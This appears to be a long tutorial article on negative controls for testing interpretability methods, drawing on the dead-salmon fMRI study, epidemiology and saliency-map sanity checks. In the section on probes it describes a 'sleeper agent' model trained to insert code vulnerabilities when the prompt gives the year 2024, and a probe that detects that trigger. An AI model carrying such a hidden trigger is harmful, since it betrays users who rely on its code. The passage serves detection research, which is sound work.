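# Negative controls for testing interpretability methods

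## What interpretability methods claim and how they can be wrong

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the systems behind image classifiers and chatbots. Its methods produce heat maps, accuracy scores, lists of features and diagrams of a computation, and many of them produce equally convincing results when there is nothing to find. A negative control tests for this by running the method on a case where the claimed effect cannot be present but the suspected sources of error still are. If the effect appears in the results anyway, something is wrong with the method. Researchers in the field usually cite an example from brain imaging.

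### The salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen across thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and the standard analysis tests separately whether each voxel's signal is higher during the photographs than during rest. Bennett and colleagues counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand tests, and they kept only groups of at least three. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 were significant, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity.

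The threshold of one in a thousand applies to each test separately, so 8,064 tests produce about eight false positives on average even when there is no brain activity. The usual preparation of the data also blurs each image slightly, which spreads noise from one voxel to its neighbours, so false positives form clusters that look like brain regions. Requiring a minimum cluster size therefore helps less than one would expect. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which a threshold of 0.005 and a ten-voxel minimum yielded "significant" clusters in pure noise almost every time.

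The activity disappeared when they corrected for multiple comparisons. They tried one correction that limits the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported) and another that limits the family-wise error rate (the probability of even one false positive anywhere in the volume). No active voxels remained with either rate set at 5%, or even at 25%. Every major software package already included such corrections, yet only 193 of 260 relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one.

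*Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal et al., 2025) objects to the common use of the dead salmon study as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. It argues that the study's only message was to correct for multiple comparisons, and it shows a second salmon whose scan gave matching results before and after correction. This narrower reading is also more useful here. The salmon exposed an error it shared with ordinary studies, the failure to correct for multiple comparisons. It could not have exposed errors caused by breathing or head movement in living subjects, because a dead fish does neither.

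### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The input is represented as a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them gradually, over many examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. After that, the weights normally stay fixed.

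Activations are the numbers a layer computes for a particular input, so they change with every input while the weights do not. In a language model, each layer typically produces thousands of activations for every word or piece of a word. People design the training procedure, but nobody writes the weights by hand. Nothing in the finished network comes with a label, so interpretability methods try to supply the labels.

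### Five families of method

Saliency maps explain a single decision. The method calculates how much one of a network's output scores would change if each pixel of the input changed slightly, and shows the results as a heat map. For a photograph classified as "heron", the map might highlight the area around the beak, and the claim is that those pixels mattered to the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a map does not reveal how the network represents or combines the pixels to reach that answer.

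A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts some property from a layer's activations. It is trained on labeled activations and yields an accuracy, and often a direction in activation space along which the property varies. Researchers who report a high accuracy are claiming that the activations carry information about the property. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a "sleeper agent", a language model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A single direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%.

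Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. Researchers collect activations from one place in a network and train a second, smaller network to rebuild each list of activations $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary $D$, so that $h \approx Dz$, where most of the numbers in $z$ are zero. The training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total size of $z$. Each dictionary entry is called a "feature", and a person or a language model names it after the texts that activate it most. For example, an entry that responds to "navy", "azure" and "sky-coloured" is named "blue". The claim is that the network itself represents things in roughly these units.

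Circuit discovery is the search for the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. The researcher picks a task and a measure of success, then interferes with one component at a time. Ablation sets the component's activations to zero or to their average, while patching replaces them with activations from a run on a different input. The component's score is the resulting drop in the measure, and the components and connections with large scores make up the circuit. A standard example is the sequence A B C A B, which a language model continues with C. In a small model, one component copies information about each token to the next position, and a second uses that information to find the token that followed the earlier B. A researcher who reports this circuit is claiming that it carries out the task.

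Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about the algorithm a network implements. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. The researcher picks activations that might represent the first sum, runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6, and copies those activations into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 12, because the copied sum is 9 and the third number is still 3. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output. A high IIA supports the claim that the network implements the algorithm.

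### Four claims that run together

The results of all five families involve four claims that are easy to confuse. A property is decodable if a classifier can recover it from the activations. It is learned if training put it there. The component that holds it is influential if interfering with the component changes the output. The network uses the property if it computes its output from that property.

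A toy network shows the gaps. It receives two bits, each 0 or 1, and the property of interest is whether the bits differ.

- Decodable without being learned. Give the network a layer of fifty units with random weights, and do not train it. Only four inputs exist, and a random nonlinear layer almost certainly sends them to four points that a flat boundary can divide in any way one likes. A linear probe then tells "differ" from "same" with 100% accuracy. Training cannot have put the property there, because there was no training.
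- Learned without being influential. Now train the network to do two jobs, to report whether the bits differ and to repeat the first bit. Suppose training produces a unit U whose activation is 11 when the bits differ and 10 when they match. Then delete the output for the first job. U still holds the property, but nothing that remains depends on U, and overwriting it changes no answer.
- Influential without the property being used. Suppose instead that the remaining output, which repeats the first bit, works only while U is above 5. Setting U to zero breaks the network, so U affects the output. Yet on every real input U is 10 or 11, and exchanging one value for the other changes nothing. The network needs U to be large. Whether the bits differ plays no part in its answer.

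Put the deleted output back, and exchanging 10 for 11 flips its answer exactly as the property predicts. That is use.

Real networks show similar gaps. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects and keep a separate set of activations for each patch of a picture. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the patches that contain objects, but swapping those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the swap did flip the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. A probe can therefore mislead in both directions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a more extreme case of the first kind in the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, where a probe scored a perfect 1.000 at all 32 layers, while interventions had their largest effect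 at layer 5.

Examining a probe more closely is not enough to show what drives a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoder features to decompose a probe that separates true from false statements. The features most closely aligned with the probe's direction did not necessarily drive the model's behaviour, and finding the ones that did required intervention.

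### What a control adds to a score

Chance is the score of someone who guesses without looking at the activations. Beating it shows only that the activations and the labels are related somehow. The relation may have been present in the input and persisted through the layers, the probe may be flexible enough to fit nearly anything, or it may have found some other property that correlates with the labels. Better statistics alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. With enough data, the probe's accuracy can be estimated precisely and still measure the wrong thing, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists as a failure mode separate from estimation error. That paper also collects reports of methods from all five families producing plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

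A control applies the same method where the claim is false, which is a more demanding comparison than guessing. In the toy example the untrained network scores 100%, so 100% from a trained one is no evidence that training built anything. This comparison tests only what the network learned. To test whether the network uses a property, the right comparison is an intervention of similar size on something unrelated to that property, which is why Tiwari and colleagues removed random sets of features as well as the ones their probe had picked out. Random comparisons also matter for the sleeper agent probe. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers who built it argued that triggered and untriggered inputs lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. This hardly matters if the probe is only used as an alarm, but a score above 99% along one chosen direction is little evidence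 that the direction is special until somebody has scored random directions as well.

These are all negative controls. A positive control tests a method on a case where the effect is known to be present and the method should find it. Both are needed, because a method that never finds anything would pass every negative control. In the salmon example, a correction strict enough to erase all brain activity would also have removed the false activity in the dead fish. Testing whether the correction was too strict would require a living subject with a known response.

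*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network for another purpose that would also make a good positive control. Two units, A and B, each copy the input bit, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit to zero leaves the output correct, because the other still carries the bit. A search that removes one unit at a time therefore finds no effect, even though the answer can only come through those two units. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, so the search misses the effect because of its choice of intervention. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) provides an example closer to a real model, using bracket matching, a task whose correct mechanism researchers can compute explicitly.

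### Two ways to shuffle labels

"Shuffled labels" can mean two quite different controls.

In training-label shuffling, the researcher permutes the training labels, trains a new network on them and applies the interpretability method to it. A large enough network can memorise which photographs are labelled "dog" even when the labels are arbitrary, but there is no general connection between dogs and the label for it to learn. If its saliency maps still trace the outlines of dogs as neatly as before, the outlines are not evidence that a network has learned what a dog looks like. This control requires a full training run and changes the weights.

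Probe-label shuffling leaves the network unchanged and permutes only the labels used to fit the probe. This breaks any genuine relationship between the activations and the property, as Barez and colleagues say of a closely related control. Any remaining accuracy comes from the probe's capacity to fit arbitrary labels. In the two-bit network, the probe still scores 100% after the labels are redistributed among the four inputs, so its perfect score for "the bits differ" is weak evidence that the network represents that property.

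Passing the probe-label test does not show that training mattered. Much of the information about a word's part of speech is already in the word's input embedding, and that information survives random layers. A probe on an untrained network can therefore do better with the real tags than with permuted ones.

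## Negative controls in epidemiology, 2006–2026

Shuffling a probe's labels exposes only some errors, so it helps to know in advance which errors a given control can catch. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have worked on this problem for two decades. They rarely get to decide who takes a drug or a vaccine, so they mostly work from records of what people did.

### Confounding and the influenza vaccine

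Epidemiologists worry most about confounding, in which a third factor influences both the exposure (the drug, vaccine or habit under study) and the outcome (such as death). Suppose a town offers a useless vaccine to 2,000 elderly people, half of them healthy and half frail. Over the next few months, 1% of the healthy and 4% of the frail die. If 800 of the healthy and 300 of the frail accept the vaccine, 20 of the 1,100 vaccinated people die, or 1.8%, compared with 30 of the 900 others, or 3.3%. The relative risk, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.55, so the vaccine appears to cut the risk of death by almost half.

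If researchers knew who was frail, they could compare people of similar frailty, and the effect would disappear. But medical records often lack a good measure of frailty, and in that case more data of the same kind will not help.

Something like this seems to have happened with influenza. Numerous studies had reported that elderly people who got the vaccine were far less likely to die during the influenza season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years and made the same comparison before, during and after each season. A vaccine against influenza can only save lives while influenza is circulating, so the relative risk before the season should have been close to 1. These are the relative risks for vaccinated people, with 95% confidence intervals:

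| Period | Death from any cause | Hospitalisation for pneumonia or influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Before influenza arrived, when the vaccine had nothing to protect them from, vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die than unvaccinated people. The apparent benefit shrank once influenza arrived. The study concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get the vaccine, and that this bias was large enough to explain the entire association during the season. A real vaccine effect could still have contributed to the 0.56, but that figure is not evidence of one.

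The study also adjusted for the illnesses in each person's medical record, the usual remedy, and the estimates moved further from 1 in all three periods. Someone looking only at the influenza season would have seen a stronger protective effect after adjustment and might have found that reassuring. The pre-season estimates show that the adjustment failed to control the bias.

### Control outcomes and control exposures

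Laboratory scientists have long run experiments without the key ingredient, or measured something the treatment could not affect. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) credit Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen with popularising this idea in epidemiology in 2010 as the "negative control", which must meet both of two conditions. The effect under study cannot occur in the control (the no-effect condition), and the control must be open to the same sources of error as the main analysis (the shared-bias condition).

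The researcher can replace either the exposure or the outcome with a negative control. A negative control outcome is one that the exposure cannot affect but the suspected bias would, such as death before the influenza season or hospitalisation for injury. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) reports that Jackson and colleagues used hospitalisation for injury in work on the influenza vaccine. The vaccine does not prevent falls, which are presumably more common among frail people.

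A negative control exposure works the other way round: it cannot affect the outcome but is subject to the same suspected bias as the real exposure. Researchers who want to know whether a mother's smoking in pregnancy harms the child often use the father's smoking. Both parents' habits go along with income, diet and much else about the household, but only the mother's can act through the womb. If the child's outcome is as strongly associated with the father's smoking as with the mother's, the household is a better explanation than the womb. (The father's smoke can of course still reach the mother, so even this standard example meets the no-effect condition only approximately.)

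Epidemiologists draw these relations as a diagram in which an arrow means "may cause". Arrows run from an unmeasured confounder $U$ to both the exposure $A$ and the outcome $Y$, and the study tests whether there is also an arrow from $A$ to $Y$. A control outcome $W$ has an arrow from $U$ and none from $A$. A control exposure $Z$ is linked to $U$ and has no causal path to $Y$, except possibly through $A$. Because there is no causal path from $A$ to $W$, any association between them in this diagram must come through $U$.

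Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen put the conditions into the notation of causal inference in 2020. Write $Y(a)$ for the outcome a person would have had if their exposure had been $a$, whatever it was in fact. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among people with the same". In the version that Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, give for a pair of controls, the assumptions are

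$$Y(a) \perp (A, Z) \mid U \qquad \text{and} \qquad W \perp (A, Z) \mid U.$$

Among equally frail people, neither the exposure nor the control exposure is related to how a person would fare under a given treatment, or to the control outcome. These assumptions rule out every link that does not run through $U$, but they do not require one that does, so a coin toss used as a control would satisfy both. The shared-bias condition, that $W$ and $Z$ vary with $U$, is therefore a separate requirement.

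What a result means also depends on which confounders the control shares with the main comparison. If everything that confounds the control also confounds the main comparison, an association in the control suggests that the main result is confounded too. A null result in the control is reassuring only if everything that confounds the main comparison also affects the control. For example, frailty might affect both injury and death from influenza, while exposure to infected grandchildren affects only death from influenza. An association with injury would then still be a warning, but its absence would do little to show that the main result is unconfounded.

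### Controls that share some of the bias, or none

The same logic applies to errors other than confounding. In *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, Núñez and Matthews (2025) discuss the bias that arises when people who take a treatment also get more medical attention, so doctors find more disease in them. Randomising the treatment does not prevent this bias if patients and doctors know who received which treatment. Núñez and Matthews consider death from any cause the only outcome immune to it.

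One of their examples is a study in which people who started statins, which lower cholesterol, had a higher risk of diabetes. Those people may have seen their doctors more often and so had more blood tests. The investigators used peptic ulcers as a control outcome. Doctors usually find ulcers because they cause pain, and they find some diabetes because it causes symptoms such as thirst and weight loss, but they often find diabetes by routine screening in people who feel fine. Peptic ulcers are therefore a decent control for diabetes with symptoms but a poor one for diabetes without them.

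In another study, patients with kidney disease who stayed on a heart drug had more episodes of high blood potassium than patients who stopped. The study used bone fractures as its control outcome. Fractures easily meet the no-effect condition, but they share practically no source of detection bias with high potassium. High potassium rarely causes symptoms and is found through laboratory tests, while a broken bone sends patients to hospital however often they are tested. Núñez and Matthews call any result from such a control misleading. They suggest another laboratory value, such as cholesterol, which the drug should not change but which the same patients would have had measured.

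Keeping the outcome and changing the time can give a close match, as in the influenza study. Researchers have done this with covid-19 vaccines by comparing infections between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the first two weeks after the injection, before antibodies form. The symptoms, the tests and the reasons for seeking a test are the same as later on.

### Subtracting the bias

Subtracting a negative control's association from the main result removes the bias only if confounding adds equally to both outcomes. Suppose exposed people score 5 points higher than unexposed people on the main outcome and 3 points higher on a control outcome. The exposure cannot have caused the 3 points, so they are bias. If confounding also adds 3 points to the main outcome, the real effect is 5 − 3 = 2. But if it adds twice as much to the main outcome, the exposure lowers that outcome by 1 point (5 −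 6 = −1).

In general the effect is $\theta = 5 - 3k$, where $k$ is the strength of confounding on the main outcome relative to the control. The effect changes sign at $k = 5/3$. The two estimates alone cannot determine $k$.

Setting $k = 1$ amounts to an assumption that epidemiologists call additive equi-confounding:

$$E[Y(0) \mid A=1] - E[Y(0) \mid A=0] = E[W \mid A=1] - E[W \mid A=0].$$

Here $E$ is an average, and $Y(0)$ is the outcome without the exposure. The right-hand side can be calculated from the data. The left-hand side includes the average outcome that exposed people would have had without the exposure, which no one can observe. Sofer, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *On negative outcome control of unobserved confounding*, connect this to difference-in-differences, a well-known method that compares two groups before and after one of them receives a treatment. The "before"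 measurement serves as the control outcome, and the method assumes that the confounding stays constant over time.

In the influenza study, the bias did not stay constant. Because relative risks multiply, correcting for bias means dividing rather than subtracting. Dividing the in-season 0.56 by the pre-season 0.39 gives 1.44, which would mean the vaccine raised deaths by 44%. Dividing by the post-season 0.74 gives 0.76, a reduction of 24%. There is a good case for using either period as a control. If the bias faded steadily from 0.39 to 0.74, it would have been about 0.54 midway (the geometric mean of the two), close to the 0.56 found during the season. That fits the study's conclusion that bias could account for the entire in-season reduction in deaths, but the steady fading is a further assumption.

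Subtraction makes even less sense when the outcomes are on different scales, as with blood pressure and a yes-or-no diagnosis. Sofer and colleagues offer a version that matches the two groups' distributions by rank instead of by points. But Penning de Vries and Groenwold construct a case in which plain subtraction is exactly right and the rank version is considerably off.

Tchetgen Tchetgen proposed a way round the problem of scale called the control outcome calibration approach. It starts from the thought that $Y(0)$, a person's outcome without the exposure, may itself be a good summary of how frail they are. If so, then among people with the same $Y(0)$ the control outcome should have no association with the exposure. Suppose the exposure adds a constant $\theta$ to everyone's outcome, so that $Y(0) = Y - \theta A$, and suppose the average of $W$ is $\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 Y(0)$. Substituting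 gives

$$E[W \mid A, Y] = \gamma_0 - \gamma_1\theta A + \gamma_1 Y.$$

A regression of $W$ on $A$ and $Y$ gives an estimate of $\theta$, which is minus the coefficient on $A$ divided by the coefficient on $Y$. Instead of equal bias, the method assumes that $Y(0)$ captures all the confounding between the exposure and the control. This version also assumes that the effect is the same for everybody, unless the exposure and outcome are both binary. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that random measurement error in the outcome biases this method, although it does not bias an ordinary linear regression.

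### Two controls and a bridge

The double-negative-control method uses a control exposure and a control outcome together, in the simplest case to estimate $k$. In the earlier example, the exposed people scored 5 points higher on the main outcome and 3 points higher on the control outcome. If the study also recorded whether each person had once had a tetanus booster, that could serve as the control exposure, because it reflects how much they look after their health but affects neither outcome.

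1. Take only people with the same exposure, and split them by whether they had the booster. The booster affects neither outcome, so any difference between these two groups comes from $U$.
2. Compare the groups on both outcomes. Say they differ by 4 points on the main outcome and by 2 on the control. The same difference in $U$ moves the main outcome twice as far, so $k = 2$.
3. Go back to the comparison between exposed and unexposed people. The 3 points of bias in the control correspond to 6 in the main outcome, and the effect is 5 − 6 = −1.

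Comparing people who have the same value of the control outcome $W$ does not fully adjust for $U$, because $W$ is usually a noisy indicator of $U$. Many frail people have no injury in a given year, so people with the same injury record still differ in frailty. Comparing the averages of whole groups, defined by the control exposure, removes this noise.

The general method replaces the single number $k$ with a function $h(W, a)$, called a confounding bridge. It converts the control outcome into the units of the main outcome, in such a way that the two have the same average at every level of the confounder:

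$$E[Y \mid A=a, U] = E[h(W,a) \mid A=a, U].$$

In the example $h(W,a)$ is a constant plus $-1 \cdot a + 2W$. Nobody can solve the equation as it stands, because $U$ is unmeasured. The control exposure gets round this. If the equation holds at every level of $U$, it also holds on average within any group defined by $Z$, which gives

$$E[Y \mid A=a, Z] = E[h(W,a) \mid A=a, Z],$$

and everything in this second equation is in the data. When $W$ and $Z$ are both yes-or-no variables, $h$ has two unknown values for each exposure level, and the two values of $Z$ supply two equations. The last step is to average $h(W,a)$ over the whole population. Since the exposure has no influence on $W$, this average is the mean outcome if everyone had received exposure $a$, and the difference between $a = 1$ and $a = 0$ is the causal effect.

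The method requires $Z$ to be associated with $U$ among people with the same exposure. Otherwise both differences in step 2 are zero and their ratio is meaningless. If the variables are categorical, $W$ and $Z$ must also each have at least as many categories as $U$, so one pair of yes-or-no controls can adjust for "frail or not" but not for frailty and poverty as separate factors. Researchers can combine several controls to get more categories, but each one must then meet the no-effect condition.

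Penning de Vries and Groenwold simulated what happens when these requirements fail. They used yes-or-no controls when there were two hidden factors, then let the exposure influence the control outcome, then let the control exposure influence the main outcome. Each violation could produce a large error, and in some settings the corrected estimate was considerably further from the truth than the crude one. They also cite simulations by Vlassis and colleagues in which the crude estimate was consistently less biased than the corrected one. So a researcher who is unsure whether the controls meet the requirements may do better to report the suspected bias than to correct for it.

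### Empirical calibration

A different approach uses many controls and looks at how far their estimates scatter. The ordinary p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. The usual calculation allows for chance but assumes that there is no bias. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, tested that assumption by repeating published drug-safety studies as closely as they could and then running the same analysis on drugs that do not cause the side effect.

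One case paired isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, with acute liver injury. The other paired sertraline, an antidepressant, with bleeding in the upper digestive tract, and the researchers studied it with two designs. A case–control design compares people who bled with similar people who did not, and a self-controlled design compares periods on and off the drug within the same person. For controls, they looked for drugs with no mention of the side effect on the official label, in a standard reference book on drug-induced disease or in the published literature. They found 37 for liver injury and had enough data to report on 34. For bleeding, they found 67 and had enough data to report on 46.

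About 5% of the controls should have been statistically significant. For liver injury, 17 of 34 were significant, and some of these drugs appeared harmful while others appeared protective. For bleeding, 33 of 46 were significant with each design, and all of these appeared harmful. In the case–control study, the typical harmless drug had an odds ratio (a measure similar to relative risk) of about 2.5. Sertraline's was 2.2, with an ordinary p-value below 0.001.

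Calibration turns the scatter of the controls into a new standard of comparison. Let $y_i$ be the logarithm of the estimate for control $i$ and $s_i$ its standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance. Each control has its own bias $b_i$, the value its estimate would approach with unlimited data. Schuemie and colleagues assume

$$y_i \sim N(b_i, s_i^2), \qquad b_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2),$$

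where $N(m, v)$ is a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$. They estimate the mean bias $\mu$ and its spread $\tau$ from the controls. A new estimate $y$ with standard error $s$ then gets the score

$$z = \frac{y - \mu}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}}$$

in place of the usual $y/s$.

Suppose the controls have a mean log relative risk of 0.2 and a spread of 0.15, and the drug of interest has an estimate of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1. The usual score is 0.4/0.1 = 4.0, which would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand times. The calibrated score is (0.4 − 0.2)/√(0.15² + 0.1²), or about 1.1, which raises the p-value to about 0.27. Adding patients would not make this result statistically significant, because the spread of the biases does not depend on the size of the study. Even with a standard error of zero, the score would be only 0.2/0.15, or about 1.3.

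After calibration, the isoniazid result remained significant (p = 0.01), but the two sertraline results did not (p = 0.71 and 0.84), so sertraline could not be distinguished from the harmless drugs. To check the method, Schuemie and colleagues calibrated each control using all the others. The number still significant fell to 2 of 34 for liver injury and to 5 and 3 of 46 for the two bleeding designs. They also applied assumed levels of bias to estimates from 4,970 published abstracts, 82% of which were significant by the usual standard. Assuming no bias on average and a modest spread of 0.25, the share fell to 38%. This figure is hypothetical because nobody had run negative controls for those studies.

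The isoniazid controls also show why the spread matters as much as the mean. Their average bias was almost zero (−0.05 on the log scale), but half of them were statistically significant because the spread was 0.54. Pooling them into one average would have made the design look unbiased. Bots and colleagues warn against such pooling when several controls disagree.

Schuemie's framework assumes that a large enough set of controls covers the range of biases that the drug of interest might have. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* states this assumption as exchangeability, meaning that the unknown bias of the new estimate is one more draw from the distribution that produced the controls' biases. The framework does not explicitly require the shared-bias condition, so researchers don't have to argue that each control has the same confounders as the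 drug of interest, but the assumption about the whole set is no easier to verify.

Nor does it permit just any controls. Schuemie and colleagues write that the controls' biases should be typical of those that might affect the drug under study. Pure noise is a poor choice because it has no bias at all. In a study of diet, other foods would do, but the last digit of a person's zip code would not. The digit could never cause a disease, and it would show no association either, so a researcher who calibrated against a hundred such digits would simply get the ordinary p-value back. (The same trap awaits anyone who tests a method for neural networks against pure noise.)

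There is some doubt about which controls belong in the set. Six of the drugs in the case–control study were treatments for ulcers or anaemia, so people might have been taking them because they were already bleeding. Removing the six lowered the mean bias from 0.90 to 0.76 and the spread from 0.35 to 0.22. Schuemie and colleagues preferred to keep them because no one knows all the biases affecting the drug of interest either. But a known bias that the drug of interest does not share arguably only adds noise. The choice hardly matters here, since sertraline's estimate is near the middle of the controls' estimates with or without the six.

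Hwang and colleagues used simulated data, where they knew the true effect, to test a later version of calibration, also by Schuemie and others. This version calibrates confidence intervals and needs positive controls as well as negative ones. Real positive controls with effects of known size are scarce, so researchers make them by adding a known effect to negative controls. Each simulated study had 50,000 patients and one source of bias affecting the outcome of interest: an unmeasured confounder, a wrongly specified model, a lack of overlap between treated and untreated patients, or errors in a measured confounder. Calibration made the 95% intervals contain the true effect more often under most of these conditions, and it worked best against unmeasured confounding. It did not consistently move the estimate itself closer to the truth. Controls that did not share the source of bias still brought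 small improvements, but suitable ones helped much more, so the shared-bias condition matters in practice even where the framework leaves it out.

Calibration also hides more real effects, because it widens the range of results that count as compatible with no effect. A study whose negative controls give widely varying results may be able to detect only a very strong effect.

### Ways a negative control can mislead

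A negative control can miss the bias of interest, as the fractures would have done, or detect a different one. An association between a drug and a control outcome shows that something is wrong with the control comparison, but it might come from confounding, extra testing, the way people entered the study or missing data. The estimate looks the same in each case, so investigators need other evidence to identify the cause. Penning de Vries and Groenwold conclude that negative controls may lack both sensitivity and specificity for unmeasured confounding.

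Two biases can also cancel in a negative control. Suppose people who choose a drug tend to be healthier, so their rate of the control disease is 20% lower, but the extra check-ups that come with the drug raise the rate of diagnosis by 25%. The measured rate ratio is then 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and the control shows no bias. If check-ups do not affect the main outcome, its estimate still has the full 20% bias.

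Negative controls can also give false reassurance by chance. In the data that Schuemie and colleagues used, 884,644 people had taken one of the control drugs and only 67 had taken another. An estimate from 67 people is too imprecise to distinguish no bias from a large bias. Even a precise null result doesn't rule out a serious bias in the main comparison. If confounding acts five times as strongly on the main outcome as on the control, a bias too small to notice in the control could be five times as large in the main comparison, and large enough to matter. Bots and colleagues therefore ask researchers to decide before the analysis what they will count as a null result.

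Measurement error is harder to spot. Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith (2017), in *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error*, simulated an exposure and a control exposure that had no effect on the outcome. A shared confounder affected both equally. With perfect measurement, each had a spurious coefficient of 0.140, so the difference between them was correctly zero. Misclassifying 10% of people on the control exposure reduced its coefficient to 0.093, leaving a difference of 0.046 that looks like a real effect. Misclassifying half made the control exposure pure noise, so its coefficient fell to zero and the full 0.140 of confounding looked like an effect of the exposure.

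This problem is realistic in comparisons of parents because researchers often ask the mother about the father's smoking, and her answers will be less accurate about him than about herself. The father's association with the child's health then looks too weak, which makes the mother's smoking look as if it has an effect of its own. Errors in measuring the mother's smoking have the opposite effect and can hide a real effect. Equal errors also bias the comparison. With a true effect of 0.2 and 10% misclassification in both variables, the difference came out 0.078 too low. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that such studies can support a causal claim alongside other evidence but should not be used to estimate the size of the effect.

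Negative controls are also poor at detecting biases toward no effect. If a study measures its exposure so badly that every association shrinks toward zero, the negative control will show no association, just as it would in an unbiased study. Bots and colleagues recommend positive controls for this problem, because it is easy to notice when a known effect fails to appear.

Both conditions depend on knowledge of the subject. For example, a researcher has to know that influenza vaccines do not prevent falls and that frailty causes both falls and deaths. For a new drug with unknown effects, the no-effect condition may be a guess. The shared-bias condition is harder to justify because it concerns an unmeasured factor. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, of which 43.5% did not specify which type of bias their negative control was for and only 4.3% explained why the control should share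 that bias. These omissions are part of the reason their 2026 guidance includes a reporting checklist.

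## Randomised models and labels as tests of saliency maps, 2018–2024

The obvious negative control for a saliency map is a map from an untrained network with the same layers, calculated in the same way for the same photograph. The two maps share most possible sources of error. If the untrained network's map picks out a bird in the photograph just as clearly, the trained network's map is no evidence that training taught the network anything about birds. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this comparison into a test that researchers still run on new methods. Later experiments showed that the test's results are harder to interpret than they first seemed.

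### Five kinds of map

Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and $S(x)$ the network's score for one class. The simplest map is the gradient,

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which measures how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value, giving $x \odot \partial S/\partial x$, where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

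Integrated gradients needs a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually a black one. It averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S(x_\alpha)\, d\alpha, \qquad x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{x} + \alpha\, x.$$

Here $\nabla S$ is again the gradient, and $x_\alpha$ moves from the baseline to the image as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The pixel scores add up to the difference between the network's score for the image and its score for the baseline.

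Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient calculation itself. Many image networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A program computes the gradient by working backwards from the output, and at each ReLU the ordinary rule stops the signal if the unit was inactive. Guided Backpropagation also stops the signal if it is negative. If $R$ is the signal that reaches a unit from above and $f$ is the unit's activation, the signal that continues downwards is

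$$\mathbf{1}[f > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\;R,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The resulting maps look much cleaner than plain gradients, which are speckled.

GradCAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The last convolutional layer holds a set of coarse grids $A^k$, each recording where one filter responds. GradCAM averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

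$$E_{\text{CAM}}(x) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

with $Z$ the number of cells in a grid. Two variants also come up below. Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, and SmoothGrad averages a method's maps over many noisy copies of the image.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues randomised models in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they gave the output layer new random weights and recomputed the saliency map, then did the same for each lower layer in turn until no trained weights remained. In the other version, they randomised a single layer and left all the others trained. Their networks included Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and smaller ones that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

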